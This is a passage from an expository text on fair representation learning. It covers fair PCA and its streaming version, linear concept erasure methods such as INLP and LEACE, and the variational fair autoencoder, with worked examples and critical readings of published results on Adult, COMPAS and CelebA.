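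Lee and colleagues found signs of such spreading in the German credit data. With k = 10, the eigenvectors of the relaxed solution with the largest eigenvalues were not always those that explained the most variance. The eleventh and later eigenvectors, which the last step of the method discards, explained a good deal of it. This may be why the semidefinite program kept 30 percent of the variance and the MMD method kept 34 percent at the same MMD². But the two methods also impose different constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation.

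The objection applies to the covariance constraint and not to the mean constraint. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, studied the same relaxation with m additional linear constraints. They prove that if the problem has a solution at all, it has an optimal one whose rank is at most

$$k + \left\lfloor \sqrt{2m + \tfrac{9}{4}} - \tfrac{3}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

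and that one can find it in polynomial time. The mean constraint is a single linear constraint. With m = 1 the added term rounds down to zero, so the rank is at most k and the relaxation stays exact. With m = 2 one extra dimension may appear. The block conditions for the covariance gap are not linear constraints of this kind, so the theorem does not cover them.

Relaxed programs with a nonlinear fairness term are sometimes still exact. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves this for a different term, which penalizes the reconstruction error of the worst-off group. The solution there is ordinary PCA on a reweighted mixture of the groups' covariance matrices, and the relaxation is exact if the mixture's kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues differ.

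## Fair PCA by eigenvectors, from a full dataset or a stream

The semidefinite program is slow and can miss the best fair projection, and the MMD method can stop at a poor local optimum. Kleindessner and colleagues' version of fair PCA avoids these problems by requiring a weaker condition, that A be uncorrelated with every linear function of Z. A few lines of eigenvector computation then give the exact optimum under this condition, in about the time ordinary PCA takes.

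### Why exact independence is too much to ask

Ideally, no function of the representation would reveal anything about A. A linear projection often cannot achieve this, and Kleindessner and colleagues give a simple example in two dimensions. Half of the people have A = 0 and sit at the origin, while the rest have A = 1 and are evenly spaced on a circle around it. Projecting onto any line through the origin leaves everyone with A = 0 at zero and moves at most two of the others there. A classifier that checks whether z is zero can therefore identify almost everyone's group.

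Fair PCA relaxes the ideal in two ways. It considers only linear functions $w^\top z + b$ of the representation, and it requires zero covariance with A instead of independence. In the circle example, neither change is enough alone. With only the first, the condition fails because the coordinate z is a linear function that depends on A. With only the second, it fails because the check for zero is a nonlinear function that correlates with A. With both, every line meets the condition because the two groups have the same mean. The relaxed problem always has a solution, but in this example the solution does not hide A.

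### From zero covariance to ordinary PCA

Let p be the share of people with A = 1 and let f, as before, be the difference between the groups' mean feature vectors. The covariance between the features and A is p(1 − p)f, and so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^\top U^\top x + b,\; A) = p(1-p)\, w^\top U^\top f .$$

This is zero for every w exactly when $U^\top f = 0$, meaning that every column of U is perpendicular to f. Since $U^\top f$ is the difference between the group means after projection, zero covariance with all linear functions of Z is equivalent to equal group means.

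It remains to find the k directions with the most variance among those perpendicular to f. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute f from the data.
2. Build a d × (d − 1) matrix R whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace perpendicular to f.
3. Compute the k eigenvectors of $R^\top \Sigma R$ with the largest eigenvalues, and make them the columns of a matrix Λ.
4. Return U = RΛ.

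Every allowed U has the form RΛ for some Λ with orthonormal columns, and it keeps variance $\mathrm{trace}(\Lambda^\top R^\top \Sigma R \Lambda)$. This is the objective of ordinary PCA with $R^\top \Sigma R$ in place of Σ, so the top k eigenvectors of $R^\top \Sigma R$ are the optimal columns of Λ. The running time grows as $nd^2 + d^3$, as it does for ordinary PCA, and k can be as large as d − 1.

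The constraint is Olfat and Aswani's earlier mean constraint with δ = 0. Without the covariance term, their relaxation is exact, so their semidefinite program would find an equally good projection, but much more slowly.

Equal means after projection are enough for full independence if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. The projected groups are still normal with a shared covariance matrix, so their distributions are identical once their means agree. In this case, given unlimited data, fair PCA solves the original problem, and the parity guarantee covers every decision rule based on Z.

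### A worked example

Take two normal groups of equal size with mean difference f = (2, 2, 0) and shared covariance matrix diag(3, 2, 1), and let k = 1. The covariance of the whole population also includes the variation between the groups:

$$\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(3,2,1) + \tfrac14 f f^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total variance is 8 and the largest eigenvalue is 4.62, so ordinary PCA keeps 57.7 percent of the variance, along the direction (0.85, 0.53, 0). In this direction, the group means are 1.67 within-group standard deviations apart. A bank that approves everyone above the midpoint would approve 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

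Fair PCA must project onto a direction perpendicular to (1, 1, 0), the direction of f. The variance is 2.5 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and 1 along the third axis, so it selects (1, −1, 0)/√2 and keeps 31.3 percent of the variance. The two groups then have the same distribution, so no rule based on Z can have a parity gap. Much of the variance is lost because the direction of f carried 4.5 of the 8 units. Only 2 of those units came from the difference between the groups, but the projection also discards the other 2.5, which were variation within the groups.

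Suppose the groups' variances along (1, −1, 0)/√2 are 1 and 4 instead of both being 2.5. The average is still 2.5, so f and Σ do not change and the algorithm returns the same direction. The group means along it are still equal. But a rule that selects everyone more than 1.36 from zero selects about 17 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. This is the largest parity gap possible here, because the two densities cross at 1.36 on either side of zero. Even selecting only those above 1.36 gives 9 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other. Zero covariance therefore doesn't guarantee parity, even when the bank uses a linear score.

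### Matching covariances as well

Kleindessner and colleagues offer a variant for this problem. It computes the eigenvectors of $R^\top(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)R$, where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the two groups' covariance matrices. An eigenvalue near zero marks a direction in which the groups have almost equal variance. The variant keeps only the l eigenvectors with the smallest absolute eigenvalues and runs ordinary PCA in the subspace they span. The user can set l from k to d − 1. A smaller l makes the groups' covariances more alike, and l = d − 1 gives plain fair PCA.

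In the worked example with unequal variances, setting l = 1 leaves only the third axis. The groups are identical on that axis, but it holds just 12.5 percent of the variance.

The variant cannot find fair directions in which group differences cancel. In the two-feature example used above against the trace relaxation, the groups match exactly along the 45-degree line. But the variant considers each eigenvector separately, and the eigenvectors are the two axes, which both have the largest possible covariance gap. With l = 1 it must pick one axis, and with l = 2 it does nothing, so no setting gives the fair direction.

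### Kernels, more groups and a dial

Fair PCA also has a kernel version, which looks for nonlinear features. Each direction is a weighted sum of the training points in the kernel's feature space, so the problem depends only on the n × n matrix of similarities between people. The solution again comes from an eigenvector problem, but the running time grows with the cube of n. The constraint equalizes the group means of k nonlinear coordinates but not their joint distribution, so a flexible classifier can still find differences between the groups.

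For m groups, the method compares each group with everyone else and requires all the group means to be equal. This removes at most m − 1 directions. The method handles several attributes in the same way. With two sexes and five racial groups, for example, it removes at most 1 + 4 = 5 directions. Matching the sexes and the racial groups separately does not match their combinations, such as Black women and white men. To match those too, a user can treat the ten combinations as ten groups, which removes up to nine directions.

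Kleindessner and colleagues also provide a way to trade fairness for accuracy. They append a scaled-down copy of the ordinary PCA representation to the fair one, giving $(U_{\text{fair}}^\top x,\ \lambda\, U_{\text{PCA}}^\top x)$ with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is small, a model trained with a penalty on large weights can make little use of the copy. But a user can divide the copy by λ to recover everything that ordinary PCA reveals, so the method is useful to an organization that trains its own model but offers no protection when the data go to someone else.

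### Results on Adult

Kleindessner and colleagues tested the method in the same setting as the MMD method, using the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as Y. The table gives their results with ten components. Each classifier cell shows accuracy followed by the parity gap, both averaged over ten random splits.

| Method | Explained variance (%) | Linear SVM | Gaussian-kernel SVM | Neural network |
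|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8 | 82.7%, 0.18 | 93.6%, 0.16 | 89.1%, 0.20 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6 | 81.3%, 0.04 | 93.4%, 0.16 | 88.2%, 0.16 |
| Covariance variant, l = 0.85d | 15.8 | 75.1%, 0.00 | 91.8%, 0.15 | 87.1%, 0.15 |
| Covariance variant, l = 0.5d | 12.8 | 75.1%, 0.00 | 86.9%, 0.09 | 82.9%, 0.07 |
| Kernel fair PCA | not comparable | 78.3%, 0.02 | 79.9%, 0.04 | 80.5%, 0.06 |

For the linear classifier, fair PCA reduces the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 and lowers accuracy by just over one point. The remaining gap is expected because the means agree exactly only on the training data and the classifier applies a cut-off. For the kernel classifier, the gap stays at 0.16.

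Part of that 0.16 may not be leakage. An accuracy of 93 percent is surprisingly high for ten numbers that keep a fifth of the variance, and a classifier that nearly reproduces the labels would show a gap after any projection, as in the German credit results above. The neural network gives a clearer comparison. Its gap after fair PCA was 0.16, about twice its gap after the semidefinite program or the MMD method, although Kleindessner and colleagues call the results similar overall.

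Each gap of zero in the table comes with an accuracy of 75.11 percent, which a classifier achieves by predicting Y = 0 for everyone, as with the strict setting of the MMD method. Such a constant prediction satisfies parity trivially. In the full comparison, five of the ten fair configurations have this accuracy and a gap of zero for the linear classifier, with the same standard deviation between splits. These results show that the linear classifier found nothing useful in Z, but they don't establish that the method removed sex while keeping information about income.

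Fair PCA involved a smaller tradeoff on COMPAS, which has only 11 features. It kept 87 percent of the variance, while ten ordinary components keep all of it. The linear classifier's accuracy hardly changed (64.8 percent before and 64.7 percent after), and its gap fell from 0.18 to 0.05. A kernel SVM, however, had a larger gap after the kernel version of fair PCA (0.26) than after ordinary PCA (0.21), even though the constraint held in the kernel's feature space.

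### Running times

The clearest advantage of the eigenvector methods is speed. In tests on synthetic data, run on a laptop, none of them took more than half a second. With 100 features and five components, the semidefinite program took more than 2,000 seconds and the MMD method about 1.3 seconds. The MMD method slowed to about 43 seconds with 800 features, and to about 290 seconds with 100 features and 50 components.

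Kleindessner and colleagues also compared fair PCA with the reductions approach, which builds the fairness constraint into the training of a particular classifier. For logistic regression on the Adult dataset and a bank's marketing data, the two methods gave similar combinations of accuracy and parity gap. Fair PCA took 0.04 seconds on average, including training the classifier, and the reductions approach took 4.6 seconds.

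The method was fast enough to process 202,599 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels, with attributes such as glasses or a moustache as A. The projection gives every face the same component along f. Faces without glasses therefore appear to gain faint glasses, making it hard to tell who originally wore them. The method worked in this sense for glasses, moustaches and beards but failed for hats and baldness, possibly because hats and heads of hair vary too much for one average difference to capture.

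### The same constraint in linear concept erasure

Researchers who study language models arrived at nearly the same method while working on concept erasure. These models represent each word or text as a long vector, and concept erasure edits the vectors so that a classifier can no longer recover some property, such as gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict A, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats this with a new classifier on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

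In a test of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated 7,500 words that lean towards "he" from 7,500 that lean towards "she". After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, which is chance level, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent.

INLP needs many rounds because the direction that a classifier uses is generally not the direction of f. Removing it leaves the group means different, so another classifier can still tell the groups apart. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead uses a single projection to remove the direction of the difference between the group means. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between words less. The unnecessary rounds also discard variance that compression should keep. On Adult with ten components, INLP kept 10.8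 percent of the variance, about half as much as fair PCA.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, derive a similar projection from the covariance matrix between the features and A. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses a singular value decomposition to find and discard the directions that covary most with A. With two groups and centred data, there is only one such direction, f. SAL then projects onto the columns of R, which is fair PCA with k = d − 1 and no further compression. In their test on word vectors, removing two directions brought a linear classifier's accuracy down to 50.2 percent. Removing only one had no effect, probably because the vectors were not centred and the first direction reflected the overall mean.

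*LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory behind all these methods. It proves that the groups have equal means exactly when no linear predictor of A achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Logistic regression and SVMs both minimize convex losses, so neither can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess on data where the group means are equal. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each person's data with their group's average cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same output, so its original loss was at least that of a constant guess.

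The theorem is narrower than the paper's claim to stop "all linear classifiers". In the example with variances 1 and 4, a linear classifier that assigns everyone above 1.36 to the group with variance 4 is right 58 percent of the time, which beats chance, although minimizing a convex loss would never find it. *LEACE* also proves that equal means are equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors, where parity means equal average scores. But lenders turn scores into decisions with a cut-off, and in the same example, the shares of the two groups above a cut-off of 1.36 differ by 16 percentage points.

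LEACE itself is the edit that changes the data least, in mean squared distance, among all linear edits that equalize the means. For two groups and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{f^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f}\, f ,$$

where μ is the overall mean. An ordinary perpendicular projection also subtracts a multiple of f, and it has the same formula without the two factors $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the worked example, LEACE moves people by a mean squared distance of 4.4, compared with 4.5 for the perpendicular projection. Both discard exactly the component along f, so one can compute either result from the other, and they reveal the same information about A to a sufficiently flexible classifier. The smaller edit matters when someone feeds the edited vectors into a model that was trained on the originals. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a common way of steering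 generative models, which removes a concept's direction from their internal activations, is a special case of LEACE.

*LEACE* reports an experiment in predicting people's professions from short biographies. Before the edit, a classifier was right 79.3 percent of the time, and its true positive rates for men and women differed by 0.198 on average across professions. After the edit, its accuracy was 77.3 percent and the difference was 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised the difference to 0.158. That is the more realistic figure for anyone planning to release a fair representation, because later users will normally train a new model.

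He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why differences among people with the same outcome tend to survive. Suppose the representation had the same mean in both groups among people with Y = 1, and also among people with Y = 0. Call these two means $m_1$ and $m_0$, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the base rates of the groups with A = 0 and A = 1. The overall group means then differ by

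$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

When the base rates differ, the overall means can be equal only if $m_1 = m_0$, and then a linear predictor can learn nothing about Y. So if fair PCA or LEACE leaves any linear information about Y, the groups must still differ among people with the same Y.

He and colleagues found such differences after LEACE in image representations from all four models they tested on CelebA. They also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the protected attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor might nevertheless take the result as a success, because an attacker who used only the representation identified chest tubes less well than one who used only the diagnosis. Their remedy equalizes the means within each diagnosis, which requires Y.

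### Fair PCA from a stream

All the fair PCA methods so far need the whole dataset, or at least a d × d matrix, in memory. The algorithm in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) processes one person's record at a time and discards it after use. It may store only about as many numbers as the d × k matrix U contains.

Their constraint again consists of directions to remove. One is f. The others are m eigenvectors of

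$$G = E[xx^\top \mid A = 1] - E[xx^\top \mid A = 0],$$

the difference between the groups' second moments. Once the projected means agree, the groups' covariances differ by exactly $U^\top G U$, so the eigenvectors of G with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. The user chooses m. Together with f, these eigenvectors span an "unfair subspace" of at most m + 1 dimensions, and fair PCA becomes ordinary PCA on whatever is perpendicular to it. A solution exists as long as k is at most d − m − 1.

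The streaming method is close to the covariance variant of Kleindessner and colleagues, which keeps the l directions with the smallest differences instead of removing the m directions with the largest. The two methods deal with the means and the covariances in different orders, but otherwise l corresponds to d − 1 − m. The streaming method therefore also misses fair directions along which differences cancel.

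The algorithm has two stages, both based on the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a symmetric matrix. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue eventually dominates. To find m eigenvectors at once, the method multiplies a d × m matrix W instead of a vector and makes its columns perpendicular again after every step.

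The first stage estimates the unfair subspace. It reads data from a block of people and computes the average of $x(x^\top W)$ for each group. The difference between the two averages estimates GW. Since $x^\top W$ contains only m numbers, the algorithm does not need to build the d × d matrix G. It makes the columns of the GW estimate perpendicular, uses them as the new W and moves on to the next block. Each block gives a slightly different estimate of G, which is why the technique is called the noisy power method. Running averages of each group's features provide f, and the algorithm adds the part of f that lies outside the span of W's columns.

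The second stage looks for the k directions with the most variance. It applies the same procedure to Σ and removes the unfair subspace from the result at every step. This stage does not use A, so the data owner needs to know people's groups only for the first part of the stream.

Lee and colleagues also found that Oja's method, the other standard algorithm for streaming PCA, does not work for the first stage. If G has eigenvalues 4, 1 and −2 and m = 2, Oja's method finds the directions for 4 and 1, but the direction for −2 reveals more about A than the one for 1 because its eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. The minus sign only means that the group with A = 0 varies more in that direction.

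The algorithm needs memory proportional to d times the larger of m and k. Lee and colleagues argue that the earlier eigenvector method does not suit a stream because the matrix R has about d² entries. Their objection applies to how that method stores the constraint, since subtracting $f(f^\top v)/\lVert f \rVert^2$ from a vector v makes it perpendicular to f and requires storing only f.

### How much data the stream must supply

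Earlier work on fair PCA did not establish how many people are enough for a projection to be both nearly fair and nearly optimal. Lee and colleagues define "probably approximately fair and optimal" (PAFO) learnability to answer this. Let N be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the true unfair subspace, and let $U_\star$ be the best projection perpendicular to it. A class of data distributions is PAFO-learnable if, for any tolerances $\varepsilon_o$ and $\varepsilon_f$ and any failure probability δ, there is a sample size beyond which some algorithm returns a U with

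$$\mathrm{trace}(U^\top \Sigma U) \ge \mathrm{trace}(U_\star^\top \Sigma U_\star) - \varepsilon_o \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert N N^\top U \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_f ,$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality for variance compares U with the best fair projection, not with ordinary PCA. The inequality for fairness limits how far the columns of U lean into the unfair subspace.

A projection can be perfectly fair in the PAFO sense and still allow a large parity gap. Since f lies in the unfair subspace, the inequality limits the distance between the projected group means to $\varepsilon_f \lVert f \rVert$. But even if $\varepsilon_f$ is zero, the covariances can differ by as much as the (m + 1)th largest absolute eigenvalue of G, and the definition does not restrict the shapes of the distributions.

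Lee and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the definition if people arrive independently from a fixed population and the relevant eigenvalues are well separated. The sample required for the first stage is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population, so the algorithm needs roughly ten times as much data when that share is 1 percent as when it is 10 percent. The first stage also needs more data when the mth and (m + 1)th absolute eigenvalues of G are closer, because the direction to remove is then harder to identify. A stricter tolerance for lost variance has the same effect, since an error in the unfair subspace makes the second stage search in the wrong place. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so a data owner cannot use it to calculate a sample size.

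The algorithm assumes a fixed population, which limits its use on streams, where customers or applicants may change over time. It also returns nothing useful if the stream ends during the first stage.

### Tests on Adult and on full-size photographs

On Adult, with 31,655 training records and two components, the streaming algorithm gave almost the same results as methods that use all the data at once. When it matched only the means, it kept 5.74 percent of the variance, and a kernel SVM trained on the projected data had an accuracy of 80.6 percent and a parity gap of 0.07. Fair PCA by Kleindessner and colleagues solves the same problem and, as expected, had identical figures. With ordinary PCA, the SVM had an accuracy of 82.4 percent and a gap of 0.19. The semidefinite program ran out of memory, and the kernel version of fair PCA took too long to finish.

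Also removing 15 or 50 eigenvectors of G brought the gap to zero but lowered accuracy to about 75.5 percent, again roughly what a classifier achieves by predicting Y = 0 for everyone.

Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm at scale on the CelebA photographs, using a small desktop machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. At full resolution, each colour channel has 218 × 178 = 38,804 pixels, so a single d × d matrix would have 1.5 billion entries and take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The 162,770 training images would not fit into the memory of an ordinary computer, so the images were read in five blocks of 32,000. The three colour channels were treated separately, with k = 1,000 and m = 2. For each channel, U has about 39 million entries, which take up 0.16 gigabytes.

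The protected attribute was whether a person wore glasses. In the reconstructed images, faces without glasses gained colourful ones, while sunglasses became blurred and something like eyes appeared behind them. These images show that fair PCA can run on data of this size, but they are weak evidence about leakage, because a classifier can detect differences that a person would miss.

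## The variational fair autoencoder

Fair PCA, except in its kernel versions, can only project the data linearly, and a linear projection often cannot hide A without losing much of the variance. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) replaced the projection with neural networks. Their variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) starts from a probabilistic model in which Z and A are independent, and adds an MMD penalty to reduce any dependence that training would otherwise leave between them. The basic model needs no labels, but Louizos and colleagues warn against using it when A and the label Y are correlated, and their fairness experiments use a version that includes Y.

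### A model that keeps Z and A apart

The model describes how a person's features could have come about. A code z comes from a fixed distribution p(z), a standard normal with independent coordinates. The decoder, a neural network, takes this code and the person's protected attribute a, and outputs a distribution for the features:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z, a).$$

Since p(z) does not depend on a, Z and A are independent in the model. Z only has to encode the variation in the data that A does not explain.

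Suppose the only feature is height, men average 176 centimetres, women average 163, and the standard deviation is 7 in both groups. The code z = 1 can mean "one standard deviation above the average for this person's sex", which the decoder converts to 183 centimetres for a man and 170 for a woman. The code z then has the same distribution in both groups, and the decoder can reconstruct everyone's height. An ordinary autoencoder has to give these two people different codes, because its decoder doesn't receive their sex as an input.

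The exact distribution of a person's code given their data, p(z | x, a), is too hard to compute when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder, approximates it with a normal distribution q(z | x, a) and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. The encoder needs A as well, because 176 centimetres is average for a man but tall for a woman, so the data owner must know A for every new person. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) points out that the encoder also cannot process a category of A that was absent from the training data.

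### The lower bound

Training would ideally maximize log p(x | a), the log-probability that the model gives to each person's actual features. This is also too hard to compute, so Louizos and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it, summed over all people:

$$\log p(x \mid a) \;\ge\; E_{q(z \mid x, a)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, a)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, a)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction. The encoder draws a code for the person, and the term is the log-probability that the decoder then gives to the true features. In the fairness experiments, all features were binary and the decoder output a probability $\pi_j$ for each one, so the term is $\sum_j [x_j \log \pi_j + (1 - x_j)\log(1 - \pi_j)]$. It is zero for a perfect reconstruction and negative otherwise.

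The second term is a charge for the information in the code. If the encoder outputs means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the charge is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The KL penalty is zero only if the encoder outputs a standard normal distribution whatever the features, in which case the code contains nothing about the person. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) to the penalty. Including information in the code is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Information about A normally doesn't, because the decoder already has A.

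The two sides of the bound differ by $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x, a)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x, a))$, the error of the encoder's approximation. This error matters for both fairness and accuracy.

### Why training encourages independence without ensuring it

Z and A are independent in the model, but users receive codes from the encoder, and these can still depend on A. Let $q_a(z)$ be the distribution of codes in group a, averaged over the people in it. Adding and subtracting $\log q_a(z)$ inside the KL term splits its average for the group into two parts:

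$$E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid X, a)\,\Vert\,p(z)) \,\big|\, A = a\big] = I(X; Z \mid A = a) + \mathrm{KL}(q_a \,\Vert\, p).$$

The first part is the mutual information between X and Z within the group, or how much Z reveals about the members' features. The second is the distance between the distribution of the group's codes and the common distribution p(z). Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, credit the same decomposition for ordinary variational autoencoders to Hoffman and Johnson.

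If the second part is zero for every group, all groups have the same distribution of codes, and the parity guarantee holds. Training pushes the groups towards this shared target, but it optimizes only the total of the two parts and the reconstruction term, so the groups can remain some distance from the target if this improves the reconstruction.

Even a small distance from the target can allow large differences in how the groups are treated. Suppose the code is a single number, normal with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0.45 in one group and −0.45 in the other. Each group is 0.1 nats from the target, so a gain of 0.1 nats in reconstruction would offset the difference. Yet a bank that approves everyone with a positive code would approve 67 percent of one group and 33 percent of the other.

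Checking that the codes of the whole population follow p(z) does not help much, since differences between groups can cancel when the groups are pooled. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) documents this problem for image classes. In an audit of five autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, the overall MMD between the codes and p(z) was a poor indicator of whether the codes depended on the digit. One model reconstructed digits almost perfectly, but when it was set to generate a particular digit from a code drawn from p(z), it produced the right digit only 16 percent of the time.

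Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, prove that independence in the model carries over to the codes if the encoder's approximation error is zero and the data are unlimited. The reasoning is short. With no error, the encoder outputs exactly p(z | x, a). If the model has also learned the true distribution of features in each group, averaging over a group gives

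$$q_a(z) = \int p(z \mid x, a)\, p(x \mid a)\, dx = p(z).$$

Neither condition holds in practice. The encoder can only output normal distributions with independent coordinates, while the exact answer may have a different shape. A finite dataset also does not determine the true distribution of features.

The KL term does provide a guarantee of a kind. Averaged over the whole population, it equals

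$$I(X; Z \mid A) + I(Z; A) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p),$$

where q is the distribution of all codes together. None of the three parts can be negative, so the KL term is an upper limit on I(Z; A), the leakage. As Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, point out, it is also an upper limit on what Z reveals about X within the groups. A data owner who used this limit to certify leakage below 0.1 nats would have to release a code with less than 0.1 nats of information about anyone's features, which would be nearly useless.

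### The MMD penalty

Louizos and colleagues therefore penalize differences between the groups' codes directly, by subtracting β times the squared MMD between the two groups' codes from the lower bound. They use a Gaussian kernel. For more than two groups, they add up the MMD between each group and the whole population, much as Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014) did earlier in *Learning unbiased features*. This takes only one term per group. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, object that MMD compares only two distributions at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of groups, but that would be true only if every group had to be compared with every other.

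The networks train on small batches of people, and the exact MMD requires the similarity of every pair in a batch. Louizos and colleagues avoid this with random Fourier features, a standard approximation of the Gaussian kernel. It works as follows:

1. Draw D random vectors $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution and D random shifts $b_j$ between 0 and 2π.
2. For each code z, compute the D numbers $\psi_j(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_j^\top z / s + b_j)$, where s is the width of the kernel.
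3. Average these numbers over the people in each group.
4. Use the squared distance between the two lists of averages as the penalty.

The approximation works because the dot product of ψ(z) and ψ(z′) is close to the Gaussian kernel's value for z and z′, and gets closer as D grows. If the codes of two groups have the same distribution, each cosine has the same average in both groups.

With D set to 500, as Louizos and colleagues chose, the approximation saves work only for batches of more than about 500 people. They used batches of 100, for which the exact MMD requires computing at most 10,000 similarities and the approximation requires 50,000 cosines. These counts suggest that the approximation was not faster in their experiments, although they call it typically much faster than the exact MMD.

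Small batches also make the penalty noisy. Tschannen and colleagues note that MMD needs a sample size on the order of the number of dimensions. The Adult codes had 50 dimensions, but a batch of 100 contains only about 33 people from the smaller group. Another weakness, which Song and colleagues point out, is that a fixed weight β doesn't let the data owner set a limit on leakage in advance. To meet such a limit, the data owner has to train the model with several values of β and measure the leakage each time.

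### The warning about training without labels

Louizos and colleagues warn that the model described so far can be harmful if someone later uses Z for prediction. If A and Y are correlated, they write, unsupervised training could yield "random or degenerate representations" with respect to Y.

The lower bound rewards the reconstruction of X and does not depend on Y, so the code may omit information that predicts Y. Any label-free compression has this problem, but giving A to the decoder makes it worse. Suppose the best predictor of Y is a yes-or-no feature that is yes for 95 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other, with groups of equal size. Without A, a decoder would need one bit from the code to reproduce this feature. With A, it needs only 0.29 bits on average, because the person's group usually predicts its value. Including the feature therefore improves the bound much less, and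 the encoder may instead use the code for something that varies more within the groups but is irrelevant to Y.

This limits the model for the insurer with the accelerometer data, who has no Y and so cannot check whether the code has lost the information needed to predict medical costs. A label-free model can still keep useful information. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, trained a closely related label-free model on handwritten digits, with the digit as A. Their decoder could draw other digits in one person's handwriting style, so the code had kept the slant and thickness of the strokes. But they showed this only with sample images, and slant and thickness probably depend on the digit much less than loan repayment or income depends on group membership.

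### The two-layer model

To keep information about Y, Louizos and colleagues add a second layer to the model:

$$y \sim p(y), \qquad z_2 \sim p(z_2), \qquad z_1 \sim p(z_1 \mid z_2, y), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z_1, a).$$

Here $z_1$ is the representation Z that users receive, and $z_2$ accounts for the variation in Z that Y does not explain. The encoder first computes $z_1$ from x and a, then predicts y from $z_1$ by logistic regression, and finally computes $z_2$ from $z_1$ and y. For a person with a known label, the lower bound becomes the average over the encoder's codes of

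$$\log p(x \mid z_1, a) - \log\frac{q(z_1 \mid x, a)}{p(z_1 \mid z_2, y)} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_2 \mid z_1, y)\,\Vert\,p(z_2)\big).$$

The terms again reward reconstruction and penalize information in the codes, now in two layers. If the label is missing, the model averages over its own prediction of y, so it can learn from both labeled and unlabeled records, which is why Louizos and colleagues call it semi-supervised. They also add α times $\log q(y \mid z_1)$ for people with known labels, which rewards codes that predict Y well.

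Using the labels weakens the pressure on Z to be independent of A. In the basic model, every group's codes have the same target, p(z). With labels, the target depends on y, so people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 can have codes in different regions. If the base rates of two groups are 60 percent and 30 percent and the regions are well separated, a bank that approves everyone in the region for Y = 1 has a parity gap of 30 points. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between A and Y can let information about A leak into Z, which the MMD penalty has to counteract. Because of this correlation, they kept α at 1 in the fairness experiments, compared with 200 for face images.

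All the fairness experiments use the two-layer model. In the results, "VAE" means this model without the MMD penalty, and "VFAE" means the model with it. Both train on the labels Y, so the results are not evidence about compression without labels.

### Results on Adult, German credit and Health

Louizos and colleagues used the same three datasets as Zemel and colleagues and reimplemented the earlier prototype method for comparison. They tested each representation with two probes, logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can detect nonlinear patterns. They drew the codes at random from the encoder's distribution instead of using its means because the added noise helped to hide A, so a data owner who released the means would reveal more about A.

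"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" probably misstates its protected attributes. It lists age for Adult and gender for German credit, but colours a plot of its Adult codes by sex. Moyer and colleagues point out that papers reporting age for Adult cite the setup of Zemel and colleagues, which uses sex.

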